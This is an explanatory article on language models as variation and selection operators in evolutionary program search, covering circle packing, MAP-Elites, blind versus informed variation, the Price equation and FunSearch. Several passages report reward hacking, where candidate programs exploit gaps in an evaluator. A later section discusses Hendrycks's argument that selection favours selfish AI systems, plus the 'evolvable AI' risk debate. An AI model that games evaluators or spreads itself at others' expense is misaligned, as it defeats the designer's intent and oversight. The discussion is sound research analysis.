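# Foundation models as mutation and selection operators in evolutionary search

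## Variation, selection and fitness, and where a foundation model enters

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for problems where scoring an answer is easier than deriving one. A program keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some of them, scores the copies, keeps the better ones and repeats. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reports that search algorithms have designed antennas that NASA flew in space and patentable electronic circuits.

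In classical evolutionary search, the alterations are random and ordinary code computes the score. Since 2022, researchers have used foundation models for one or both of these jobs. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that is pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Designers have traditionally steered the search through the score, so it matters who or what does the scoring and what kind of candidates are scored.

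### A program that packs circles

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) tests an open-source search system from Sakana AI on a small geometry problem. The goal is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if both x and y are between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii.

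Recent systems evolve a program that looks for good coordinates rather than evolving the coordinates directly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give two reasons. Many good mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, so searching among programs favours tidy solutions. A call to a language model also takes far more computation than moving a circle slightly, so it makes sense to use each call to produce a search procedure that can then try millions of layouts, using little computation for each.

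*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) implements a very small version of the loop in about 400 lines of Python. The loop begins with a seed program, a simple solver that starts from many random layouts and refines each one numerically. In every round, a script sends a language model the current best solver and requests a complete replacement. This step is the variation operator, which makes new candidates from old ones. Variation is called mutation when it changes one parent and crossover when it combines several. The script then runs the new solver for up to two minutes on each of twelve problem sizes, from 26 circles to 114, and a separate checker confirms that the packings are legal and adds up the radii. If the total beats the best so far, the new solver becomes the current best. Otherwise, the script discards it.

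The fitness function is the rule that gives a candidate its score, here the sum of the radii of a legal packing. The evaluator is whatever computes that score, here Sander's checker. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the checker can accept a packing that breaks the rule if it fails to detect an overlap.

Sander's run also shows why it helps to check which part of a loop produced a result. The run beat ten records on Packomania, a public table of best-known packings, but the seed program had beaten all ten before the model proposed anything, so they are no evidence that the model works as a mutation operator. The model raised the total over the twelve sizes from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%, and nearly all of that gain came in the first five rounds. Of fourteen requests to the model, eight produced a new champion, five produced a solver that the script rejected, and one produced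 no code.

### Archive, parents and islands

Sander's script keeps one champion, but most systems keep an archive of past candidates from which they draw parents. They do this because a search that always builds on its current best tends to get stuck. For example, a packing in neat rows may be impossible to improve by small changes even though a very different layout would beat it, and the search may have to accept worse packings before it reaches that layout.

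Lange and colleagues implemented several ways of choosing parents. One ranks programs by fitness and picks the one at rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). With α = 0, every program has the same chance. With α = 1 and three programs, the chances are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. As α grows, the method approaches hill climbing, which always picks the best program. Another method weights each program by the product of two numbers. The first rises with how far the program's fitness exceeds the median, and the second, 1/(1 + number of offspring), favours programs with few offspring. In their circle-packing tests, hill climbing started well but soon levelled off, while weighted selection kept improving. Always mutating the seed program, without using the search's results, did worst.

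Elitism means keeping the best candidate found so far, so that later variation cannot lose it. It does not maintain diversity, so many systems divide the population into islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members. ShinkaEvolve prevents each island's best program from migrating, to preserve what is distinctive about that island. In the ablations in *CodeEvolve* (2025), migration was crucial to strong results, but too much of it reduced diversity.

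Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each of many kinds. Its standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced. The user picks a performance measure and a few features of interest, and the features define a grid. For robots, the measure might be speed and the features height and weight. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, varies its occupant, measures the offspring's features and performance, and puts the offspring in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse. Because elitism applies within each cell, a slow robot can survive if it is the fastest found for its height and weight.

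In program search the features are usually cruder. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves document-retrieval algorithms, sorts programs by code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population, and gives each island its own grid. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind mentions islands and MAP-Elites as inspiration for its program-evolving system, AlphaEvolve, but gives no details. Outsiders therefore know the combination mainly through OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart.

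### Two ways to mutate a program

Genetic programming, the classical way to evolve programs, treats a program as a tree of operations. Suppose the seed sets the horizontal position of circle number i, counting from zero, with the formula 0.5 + 0.3·cos(i). A standard mutation picks a random branch, say 0.3·cos(i), and replaces it with a randomly generated one, say i/7. The new formula, 0.5 + i/7, is valid code, but it places the centre of every circle from number 4 onwards outside the square. The mutation operator has no way to detect this, so the evaluator has to.

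A language-model mutation starts from a prompt. ShinkaEvolve shows the model the parent program, its performance figures and any textual feedback from the run, and asks for a targeted edit. Sometimes it asks for a full rewrite instead, or adds another program from the archive and asks the model to combine the two. Sander's prompt contains the problem description, the champion's source code, a scoreboard for each problem size and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. In the fourth round, the model wrote a solver that starts from a hexagonal lattice. This is a sensible way to begin packing circles, and random edits would be very unlikely to produce it.

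*Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes the classical operators as uninformed, because they shuffle symbols without regard to meaning, and the model-based ones as learned proposal operators. The usual terms are blind and informed variation. Blind variation uses no information about which changes are likely to succeed, but it need not be uniformly random. An operator that prefers small branches to large ones is still blind if that preference is unrelated to success on the task.

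Variation can be more or less informed. *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (Ono, Harada and Miura, 2026) evolves test problems on which one optimisation algorithm beats another. Its prompt states this goal and shows the model existing examples, one for mutation and two for crossover, without their scores. Giving the model information also doesn't guarantee working code. When Sander tried the loop on mixed-integer programming, a harder class of optimisation problem, code generation failed 75% of the time.

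Brandenberger and colleagues note that classical operators need almost no compute, so a search can run millions of evaluations over a large population, whereas systems that pay for every model call often shrink the population to dozens or low hundreds. A search with so few candidates relies much more on each proposal being good.

### Where fitness comes from

In all the examples so far, the score comes from outside the population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, compares this to horse breeding, with the fitness function automating the breeder's decision about which animals mate. In nature, an organism's fitness is endogenous, meaning that it arises from survival and reproduction within the system rather than from an external function.

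Some computer experiments, like nature, select without an explicit score. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) describes one such system, Thomas Ray's Tierra, from 1991. Small programs copied themselves into free memory, and the operating system removed older ones when the memory filled up. Programs evolved that copied themselves faster, and so did parasites that used their neighbours' copying code. Ray argued that under an imposed score "the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions". But every run eventually stalled, after which only neutral changes appeared. Avida, a later system, combines self-copying with imposed goals, since its programs copy themselves faster if they solve computing problems set by the user.

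Deleting the fitness score does not remove all of the designer's preferences. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, removed the fitness function and found that evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, although the complexity of the organisms levelled off in every one of them. The system still chooses survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability, which are criteria Sharma picked.

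A model judge is a foundation model whose output ranks, accepts or rejects candidates. It differs from both a hand-written score and endogenous fitness. Its standards come from its training data, and the designer can call them up with a prompt but cannot read them line by line as with a hand-written score. Its ratings come from outside the population, so a candidate survives because it was rated well, whereas under endogenous fitness it survives because it managed to reproduce.

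### Four combinations

A search can use blind or informed variation, and it can score candidates with code or with a model. The classical genetic algorithm uses blind variation and scores with code. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, also scores with code, but uses a language model to write the variants.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), which does the reverse, using a pretrained vision model to score images from lifelike simulations. Variation is blind in only some of its experiments. To collect a varied set of simulations, ASAL uses a genetic algorithm that picks parents at random and mutates them, but other runs use an optimiser that adapts to earlier scores, gradient descent, or an exhaustive check of all 262,144 rules in a family. In *Quality-Diversity through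 AI Feedback* (2023), language models do both jobs, writing new stories and opinion pieces and judging them for a MAP-Elites grid.

| | Coded evaluator | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind variation | Classical genetic algorithm | ASAL, in its runs with a genetic algorithm |
| Informed variation | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve | *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* |

OMNI fits only loosely in the right-hand column. A language model selects tasks that seem new and worthwhile, and a learner trains on them, but there is little evolution in the sense of a population of candidates with offspring.

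Real systems can also fit more than one column. ShinkaEvolve scores packings with code, but when a new program looks nearly identical to an old one, it asks a language model whether the difference is meaningful and drops the program if not. This extra check made only a marginal difference in Lange and colleagues' tests. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to reject programs that exploit the evaluator.

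The task does not determine the column either. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) worked on the same 26-circle problem and used the models' confidence as fitness, without running any of the programs during the search. It reached 2.635896, comparable to the best systems that do run them. But the reported figure is the highest true score in a final sample of candidates, so the final selection still used a coded score.

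### What a designer controls

"Control over fitness" covers three separate things, and a change to the search can affect one of them while leaving the others alone.

In circle packing, a person sets the criterion, which is to maximise the sum of the radii. Lange and colleagues list this as a limitation of ShinkaEvolve, because a human expert has to write the objective and the evaluation for every new task.

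Another question is whether the winners do what the criterion was meant to measure. If a checker allows overlaps smaller than some tolerance, a program can raise its score by overlapping its circles by just that much. Scoring well on the evaluator without doing what its designer meant is known as reward hacking. Georgiev and colleagues encountered it with AlphaEvolve, for example when their evaluator tested a condition only at sample points, although it should have held everywhere. Sander's checker allows no tolerance and shares no code with the solvers, which removes the obvious loopholes for a problem this simple.

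Finally, the variation operator strongly influences which of the acceptable candidates the search finds. Many different programs pack circles well, and the score does not depend on how they do it. The winning program in ShinkaEvolve starts from a golden-angle spiral, while one printed in *EvoAlloc* (2026) tries five starting layouts in turn, including a hexagonal one. The choice of approach hardly matters for circles, but it matters more when the candidates are programs that people will deploy, or stories that people will read, and the score captures only part of what they care about.

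A model that proposes candidates leaves the written criterion unchanged, but its training influences which acceptable solutions it produces, and it may be better than random edits at finding gaps in the evaluator. A model that judges candidates replaces part of the criterion. Either could weaken the designer's control over the search. A language model could also strengthen that control, because it can at least read a description of the designer's intention, which a random edit cannot use. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results and that AlphaEvolve followed the gist of the advice, so the designer can steer the search in a way that random variation does not allow.

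## Theory: what informed variation does to a designer's control

Psychologists and philosophers argued about blind and informed variation long before language models existed. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, meaning that a mind produces ideas without knowing which will work and keeps the ones that do. Critics replied that scientists plainly don't guess blindly. Much of the dispute arose because "blind" has several senses, only one of which applies to a language model.

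### What "blind" means

In the strictest sense, variation is blind only if every possible variant is equally likely. Campbell sometimes wrote as if he meant this. But as Kronfeldner points out in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* (2009), even biological mutation isn't blind in this sense, because some parts of a genome mutate more often than others and ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate.

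A looser sense requires only that variation be uncorrelated with fitness, so the operator may favour some variants as long as they are no fitter on average than the rest.

In a still looser sense, variation is blind if it is uninformed about need. Under a definition Kronfeldner borrows from the philosopher Elliott Sober, mutation is directed if variant A is more likely to mutate into variant a than the reverse, and if this is because a is fitter. If the difference has some other cause, such as the chemistry of DNA, the mutation is blind even though it favours the fitter variant. *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* reports a possible case in a small plant, which mutates less in the parts of its genome where mutations do the most harm. If the finding holds, the plant's mutations correlate with fitness. But past evolution produced that pattern, and it carries no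 information about what would help the plant now.

Campbell later retreated to the much weaker claim that ideas are "unjustified", meaning that their origin doesn't guarantee that they are right. Bickhard and Campbell use the word "unforesighted". Kronfeldner objects that this saves the theory by making it nearly trivial, since any guess that might fail now counts as blind.

| Sense of "blind" | Random edit to a program | Language model that reads the task, parent and score |
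|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Usually not | No |
| Uncorrelated with fitness | Usually | No, if its proposals beat random ones |
| Uninformed about need | Yes | No |
| Unjustified | Yes | Yes |

Random edits and language models clearly differ only in the "uninformed" row, so that row matters most here. Correlation with fitness has to be checked task by task. Sander's model, for example, usually failed to write working code for mixed-integer programming. A language model's proposals also remain unjustified, so every system still runs them through an evaluator.

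Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about that usefulness. This distinguishes informed proposals from lucky ones. A model might often propose hexagonal lattices because its training data included the mathematics of packing, or because hexagons are common in code. The probability could be the same in both cases, but only the first is informed. Gabora (2013) rejects the comparison between creativity and selection because each sketch an artist makes changes the criteria for judging the next. Her objection has less force against a search with a coded evaluator, because its criteria stay the same throughout.

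Another defense of Campbell, given in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, is that a person's expectations about what will work come from earlier trial and error, so all informed variation eventually goes back to blind variation. Something similar is presumably true of language models, which learn from text that records much human trial and error. But the designer of a search did not run those earlier trials, and the people who did were selecting for other things. Campbell himself saw a drawback to inherited knowledge. In a passage quoted in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?*, he calls the rules of thumb in Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, partial truths and concludes that "some unusual solutions are ruled out".

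Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 work on cultural evolution contains the closest existing description of what a language model does to a program. In what they call guided variation, people learn a practice, improve it by their own judgement and pass on the improved version. The variants that enter the population are therefore already biased towards what works. Kronfeldner notes that guided variation does not specify how each person arrived at the improvement, so the idea can apply to a language model without any theory of how the model works inside.

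### When a bias in the supply of variants matters

According to *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, the view that a bias in the supply of variants can't affect the outcome much when selection is strong comes from the mid-century synthesis of genetics and Darwinism. In that view, a population already contains abundant variation, selection changes the frequencies of existing variants, and new mutations hardly matter.

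In 2001, Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus argued that mutation bias matters far more when evolution has to wait for new mutations. Suppose one beneficial mutation arises ten times as often as another but gives half the advantage. When mutations are rare and advantages small, the chance that a new mutation spreads is roughly proportional to its advantage. The common mutation is therefore about five times as likely to prevail, even though the other is better. *Constructive neutral evolution* describes evolution as introducing variants and then sorting them, with bias possible at either step. Because new variants arrive slowly, a bias in introduction influences the result even when selection does all the sorting.

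A classical genetic algorithm with a huge population resembles the abundant gene pool. A search that keeps a few dozen candidates, with every model call costing money, is closer to the situation Yampolsky and Stoltzfus described. The operator's bias should therefore matter more in the second kind of search, whether or not the operator is informed.

In bacteria, mutation bias also affects the supply of beneficial mutations. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) engineered strains of *E. coli* in which between 2% and 97% of single-letter mutations were transitions, meaning swaps between chemically similar DNA bases. The usual figure is about 54%, and it would be about 33% without any bias. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports that strains favouring normally rare mutations reached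 a broader set of beneficial ones, because evolution had already used up many of the good mutations that *E. coli* produces most readily. Exaggerating the usual bias cut the supply of beneficial mutations by up to a factor of ten.

*Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* found a related trade-off, in which a spot in the genome that mutates often can supply a useful trait quickly but can also mask slower routes to a fitter result. By analogy, a language model may excel at reaching good known solutions but make an unfamiliar, better one harder to find. Switching to a model that tends to propose different changes might then help more than further calls to the same one.

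### Selection and transmission in one equation

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is its fitness (number of offspring), and a bar marks a population average. In the second term, Δz is the difference between a parent's trait value and its offspring's average trait value. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is transmission, which covers everything that makes offspring differ systematically from their parents, including mutation bias and guided variation.

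Suppose a search contains two types of program, A and B, each making up half the population. The evaluator gives A a fitness of 1.2 and B a fitness of 1.0, so average fitness is 1.1. But the variation operator turns A into B with probability 0.20 and B into A with probability only 0.02. If z is 1 for A and 0 for B, the average of z is A's share of the population.

- Selection: Cov(w, z) = 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by 1.1 gives +0.045.
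- Transmission: E(w·Δz) = 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.20) + 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.02 = −0.11. Dividing by 1.1 gives −0.100.

A's share therefore falls from 50% to about 44.5% in one generation, although A is the fitter type. The share, p, stops changing when 0.2p² + 0.06p − 0.02 = 0, so it settles at 20%.

If the total mutation rate stays the same but is split evenly, at 0.11 in each direction, A settles at 64%. The fitness function is the same in both cases, so the bias alone moves the fitter type from a clear majority to a small minority. Selection still has some effect under the biased operator, because without it A would settle at 9%. But A would need a fitness of 1.6 to hold even half the population.

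The same term can also help the designer. An operator that used knowledge of the task to turn B into A more often than the reverse would add to the effect of selection. The equation depends only on the size and direction of the change between parent and offspring, so an informed improvement counts the same as a lucky one.

### What elitism protects

In this example, the search can lose its best type by accident. If A makes up 20% of a large population and the next generation consists of ten random draws from it, the chance of drawing no A is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With elitism, once a search has found an A, no amount of mutation bias can remove the last one.

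Elitism can preserve a candidate only after the operator has proposed it. If the operator produces a particular candidate with probability q on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Probability per draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |
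| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

If each draw has a small probability q of producing a given program, a search needs about 3/q draws for a 95% chance of finding it. In a real search q changes as parents and prompts change, but the formula shows how many blind draws that take little compute can sometimes beat fewer informed draws that take more. Suppose a random operator has a one-in-a-million chance of writing some odd but excellent program, and a language model is ten times as likely to write it. Ten million random edits will almost certainly find the program, while 1,000 model calls have a 1% chance. The model can easily have the advantage on a long, conventional program, which random edits might need trillions of attempts to assemble.

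Elitism also preserves whatever scores best, including a program that exploits a gap in the evaluator.

### How the variation operator breaks ties

A second result concerns the candidates that score well enough to be kept. Suppose the operator proposes candidate x with probability q(x), and the search keeps a candidate exactly when its score passes a threshold. Let Q be the total probability of all passing candidates. By the definition of conditional probability, a kept candidate is x with probability q(x)/Q if x passes, and zero if it doesn't.

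The outcome follows the operator's distribution, restricted to the candidates that pass. If candidates x and y both pass, the odds of getting x rather than y are q(x) to q(y), and the evaluator does not affect those odds. The same odds apply if the search stops at the first candidate that passes.

Suppose three programs sort a list correctly within the time limit, and a model writes them 6%, 3% and 1% of the time. The other 90% of its proposals fail. The three programs then make up 60%, 30% and 10% of those kept. If the designer tightens the time limit so that the most common program fails, the other two make up 75% and 25%. The designer decides which programs can pass, but their relative shares depend on how often the model writes them.

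Keeping only the top scorer leaves fewer ties, but ties remain common when the score has a ceiling, as when code is scored on whether it passes every test. *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* makes the same point about bacteria, saying that mutation bias is obviously important when several genetic routes lead to an adaptive trait with similar fitness.

Blind operators break ties too. A random edit that tends to produce short programs will fill the passing set with short programs, and the designer may not have wanted that either. But the designer can work out a blind operator's tendencies by reading its code, and they usually concern simple properties such as length. A language model's tendencies come from its training data, and the designer can learn about them only by sampling. They can be as specific as which software library a program depends on.

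One remedy is to put whatever matters into the score, which breaks the tie. Another is a MAP-Elites grid, which stops common kinds of candidate from crowding out rare ones that the search has already found.

### Spending a budget of model calls

If each call is expensive, a designer has to decide which calls to make. Brandenberger and colleagues study this decision using a framework with three operators, each with its own cost: generation from scratch, mutation of one candidate, and recombination (crossover) of two or more. A policy uses the feedback so far to choose the next operator and its parents, and its value is the expected best score found within the budget. The researchers prove three results about this setting.

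The simplest model concerns drift, or whether an operator tends to preserve a parent's quality. Each candidate is a number, which is also its score. Generation draws from a standard normal distribution, so most of its candidates fall between −2 and 2. Mutation multiplies the parent by μ and adds random noise.

If μ is below 1, mutation pulls a good candidate back towards zero, and the best score grows only in proportion to √(2 ln n), where n is the number of calls. When mutation is no better than starting afresh, the best score is about 3.7 after 1,000 calls and 5.3 after a million. If μ is exactly 1, the policy can make two mutants, keep the better one and repeat. With noise of the same size as in generation, each pair of calls adds about 0.56, so 1,000 calls give a score of roughly 280. If μ is above 1, growth is exponential. At μ = 1.01, a candidate that starts at 1 would reach about 21,000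 on average after 1,000 mutations. The same thresholds hold for recombination.

This can rarely continue for long in real tasks. The score in this example has no upper limit, whereas circles in a square have a maximum size, and in Sander's run nearly all the improvement came in the first five rounds.

Their second result is that some problems need all three operators. Brandenberger and colleagues construct one on a square with a single peak. Generation nearly always returns one bottom corner and only rarely the other. Recombination finds midpoints along the bottom edge, and mutation moves straight up. With too little generation, a policy probably misses the rare corner. With too little recombination, it can't line up under the peak, and with too little mutation, it stays too low. The example proves that such problems exist, but it doesn't show how a designer should divide the budget on a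 new problem.

The third result is about diversity. The task is to discover a hidden string of n bits. Each generated candidate is a random equation that the string satisfies, and recombination adds two equations together. If the policy can store w candidates at a time, it needs on the order of w + 2^(n−w) queries. Ignoring constant factors, a 30-bit string takes about 31 queries if the policy can store 30 candidates, but more than a million if it can store only 10. Adding stored equations together gives no new information, so a policy with little storage has to keep generating candidates until it happens to get a useful equation.

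In all three results the score is correct by assumption, so they can show how quickly a search reaches a high score but not whether a high-scoring candidate does what a designer meant. The diversity result does bear on tie-breaking, however. In the problem it covers, new directions come only from generation, which Brandenberger and colleagues assume to be uniform. A language model's generation is far from uniform, so a direction it rarely proposes may stay missing however well the search recombines what it has.

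### Weaker control, a new lever, or only speed

These results bear on three positions about informed variation.

Informed variation changes only the speed of a search when the problem has one best answer and the budget is ample. With elitism and some positive probability for every candidate, the chance of finding the best one, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, approaches 1 as n grows, so any such operator finds it eventually and a better operator finds it sooner. With 1,000 calls, though, a candidate with a one-in-a-million chance per call is effectively out of reach. More draws don't help with ties either, because q(x)/Q does not depend on n. A search that runs ten times as long keeps ten times as many passing candidates in the same proportions.

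Informed variation weakens a designer's control only if its tendencies are harder to predict or correct than those of a random operator. The best argument that it does weaken control is that the operator's tendencies help decide between candidates with equal fitness, especially when a small budget means that the search sees few alternatives. A model may also be good at finding exploits, which is a further concern. But designers don't choose the tie-breaker in any detail under blind variation either.

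Whether they are harder to correct depends on the prompt, which random operators don't have. In *EvoX* (2026), a small model reads the problem description and writes prompts that each request a different kind of change. The search then chooses among them. In the formula, a prompt replaces q with a new distribution. If it raises a neglected candidate's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of finding that candidate in 1,000 draws rises from about 10% to near certainty. This gives whoever writes the prompt more control, though in EvoX the writer is mostly software designed to maximise the score.

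The model also has to respond to the prompt as intended. *ELMER* (2026) compared a mutation operator trained on the behaviour of its edits with one that relied on the prompt alone. When the requested strength of mutation changed, the trained operator made different types of edits, while the prompt-only one stayed "nearly invariant". Georgiev and colleagues had more success giving AlphaEvolve expert advice, but advice about mathematics and a request for bolder edits are different instructions, and a model may follow one and ignore the other. Designers therefore need to test prompting for each model and each kind of instruction. If the model follows the prompt, informed variation can give the designer more control than random edits did over which acceptable candidates turn up; otherwise, that depends on the model's training.

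### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies evolutionary reasoning to AI development as a whole, where no single designer assigns the scores. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. One of his examples is a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI has more options than its rivals' AIs, so it performs better and other companies copy it.

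Hendrycks bases the general claim on three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Later versions can resemble earlier ones without reproduction if engineers customise an existing model or reuse its architecture and training data.

One objection is that lessons from blind evolution may not carry over to AI development, which is informed by engineers who make changes on purpose, increasingly with help from AI systems. *Instrumental succession* makes the related argument that many predictions rest on the mistaken assumption that advanced AI will behave like an organism, even though AIs are engineered rather than evolved.

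This is a fair warning against assuming that AIs share the drives of animals, but it doesn't remove AI from the scope of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions don't require variation to be blind, and neither does the similar list of variation, fitness differences and inheritance that Godfrey-Smith (2007) examines in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Kronfeldner explains why partly informed variation still needs selection. Selection becomes superfluous only if the process that creates variants always gets them right, and neither engineers nor language models come close to that.

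Informed variation can still change how far selection shifts a population. Suppose that type A in the earlier example is a selfish AI with a 20% advantage and type B a restrained one. If developers retrain a fifth of the selfish systems in each generation, and few systems change the other way, the selfish type settles at 20% instead of taking over. This weakens the argument considerably, but only as long as developers keep aiming at restraint. If the selfish type's fitness rises to 1.6, the same retraining leaves it at half the population. And if developers use their knowledge to build whatever sells best, their changes push in the same direction as selection, and faster than blind mutation would. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on whether competition will weaken safety measures, as he expects, and the fact that developers make informed changes does not settle that.

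Evolutionary biologists have recently joined this debate. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI", systems that replicate, inherit, vary and undergo selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, highlight the trio's distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. A search for circle packings is a breeder setting. Hendrycks is mostly concerned with ecosystems, where fitness arises within the system and the designer has no evaluator to fix.

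In a published commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a serious threat but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) by citing the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. The principle is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that Boudry is wrong about how close the threat is.

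Rana and Singh propose a more measurable approach, an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole agentic system around a model, because regulators need a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to warrant controls. Based on the Price equation, such an assessment could start by measuring how much faster some variants spread than others and how strongly the changes developers make between versions counteract that selection.

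## Published systems in which a model rewrites programs and code scores them

The search for circle packings is what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call a breeder setting, because a person writes the code that assigns the score. The same is true of the best-known systems in which a language model rewrites programs. These systems differ in what else the person fixes, such as the starting program, the parts of it that can change and the text the model reads. Between 2022 and 2026, the model's share of the work grew from small changes to a function that builds a toy robot to edits across whole files of code, some of which Google runs in production.

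### Evolution through Large Models

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, used a language model as a mutation operator. The model had learned from records of code changes to predict the edit, or diff, from the original file and the commit message, a programmer's short note on what changed. It had 300 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

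Each mutation began with one of three messages, drawn at random. One stated only that the programmer had changed the robot-building function (40% of the time). Another mentioned changed parameters, and the third a small change (30% each). None described the task or gave the parent's score, so although the model had learned which edits programmers tend to make, it had little information about which would help here.

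A preliminary test on broken code shows how useful that knowledge is. The program had to add four bits and return the remainder after division by two. The researchers planted up to five bugs by misnaming the four variables and changing the two to a three, and a single mutation had to fix them all. Conventional random mutation became exponentially less likely to succeed with each extra bug and never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts, but the model did. Random corrections are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 1% chance, all five would occur together about once in ten billion attempts. The model's chance of success falls much less with each bug if it tends to correct the same kind of mistake everywhere at once.

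The main experiment evolved Python programs that build Sodaracers, two-dimensional robots made of point masses and oscillating springs. The score was the distance a robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. A MAP-Elites grid sorted the robots by height, width and mass, with 12 bins for each, giving 1,728 cells. Each run started from a simple hand-written robot and evaluated 1,024,000 mutations. Most starting robots led to a nearly full grid, and the runs produced hundreds of thousands of working robots in a domain absent from the model's training data.

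Lehman and colleagues wrote the score, the grid and the seed programs, and the choice of seed affected the results in ways the score did not capture. One seed arranged its masses in a circle, and its descendants had the highest average quality. But they tended to move chaotically, in ways that seemed to suit only flat ground. The researchers also wanted robots that could move on other terrain, so after the search they excluded those runs by hand from the data used for later training.

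The researchers also chose a program format that suited the model. It made more useful changes when they provided a small class with methods for adding joints and muscles, which looks more like ordinary Python than a data structure listing masses and springs. They also trained the model further on edits that MAP-Elites had accepted. More of its edits then ran without errors, and the search filled more cells. In preliminary experiments, further rounds of training helped less.

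*Evolution through Large Models* needed a model trained on diffs, but ordinary code models can also generate variants of programs. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the prompt contains several parent programs, and the model continues the pattern with a new one. On the robot task, about 30% of the offspring from a 6-billion-parameter model were valid robots, and this model found fitter and more diverse robots than smaller models did. FunSearch builds its prompts similarly.

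### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and applied it to open problems in mathematics. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings, with every digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings add up to zero. Each position is added separately, and only the remainder after division by 3 counts. Of the nine two-digit strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set of the largest possible size. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 33, which counts as 00. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only for strings of up to six digits.

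The user gives FunSearch a program that is mostly fixed. In the code that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print, a fixed solver gives every string a priority, sorts the strings, and goes down the list adding each one that keeps the collection a cap set. An evaluation function then checks that the collection is a cap set and returns its size. Only the function that assigns priorities evolves, and the seed version assigns zero to every string. If the program lists the strings in counting order, this seed already builds a cap set of 2ⁿ strings, where n is the number of digits in each string, or 256 strings for eight digits.

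The fixed solver, called a skeleton, gives the designer a lot of control. A bad priority function can crash or produce a small cap set, but it can't produce an illegal one because the solver checks every addition. The model only has to write the short function that is hardest for a person to think of.

To make a prompt, FunSearch draws two programs from the archive and places the lower-scoring one first. It names their priority functions version 0 and version 1, then adds only the first line of a version 2. The model writes the body, continuing a series arranged in rising order of quality. The prompt contains little else about the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suspect that the model makes little use of the context anyway, and they describe the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional good ideas. The model, Codey, received no extra training for the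 task, and the published results used around a million samples.

FunSearch divides its archive into islands. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. A group that scores T points higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent. T falls as the island fills, which makes the best groups more likely to be picked, and periodically returns to its starting value.

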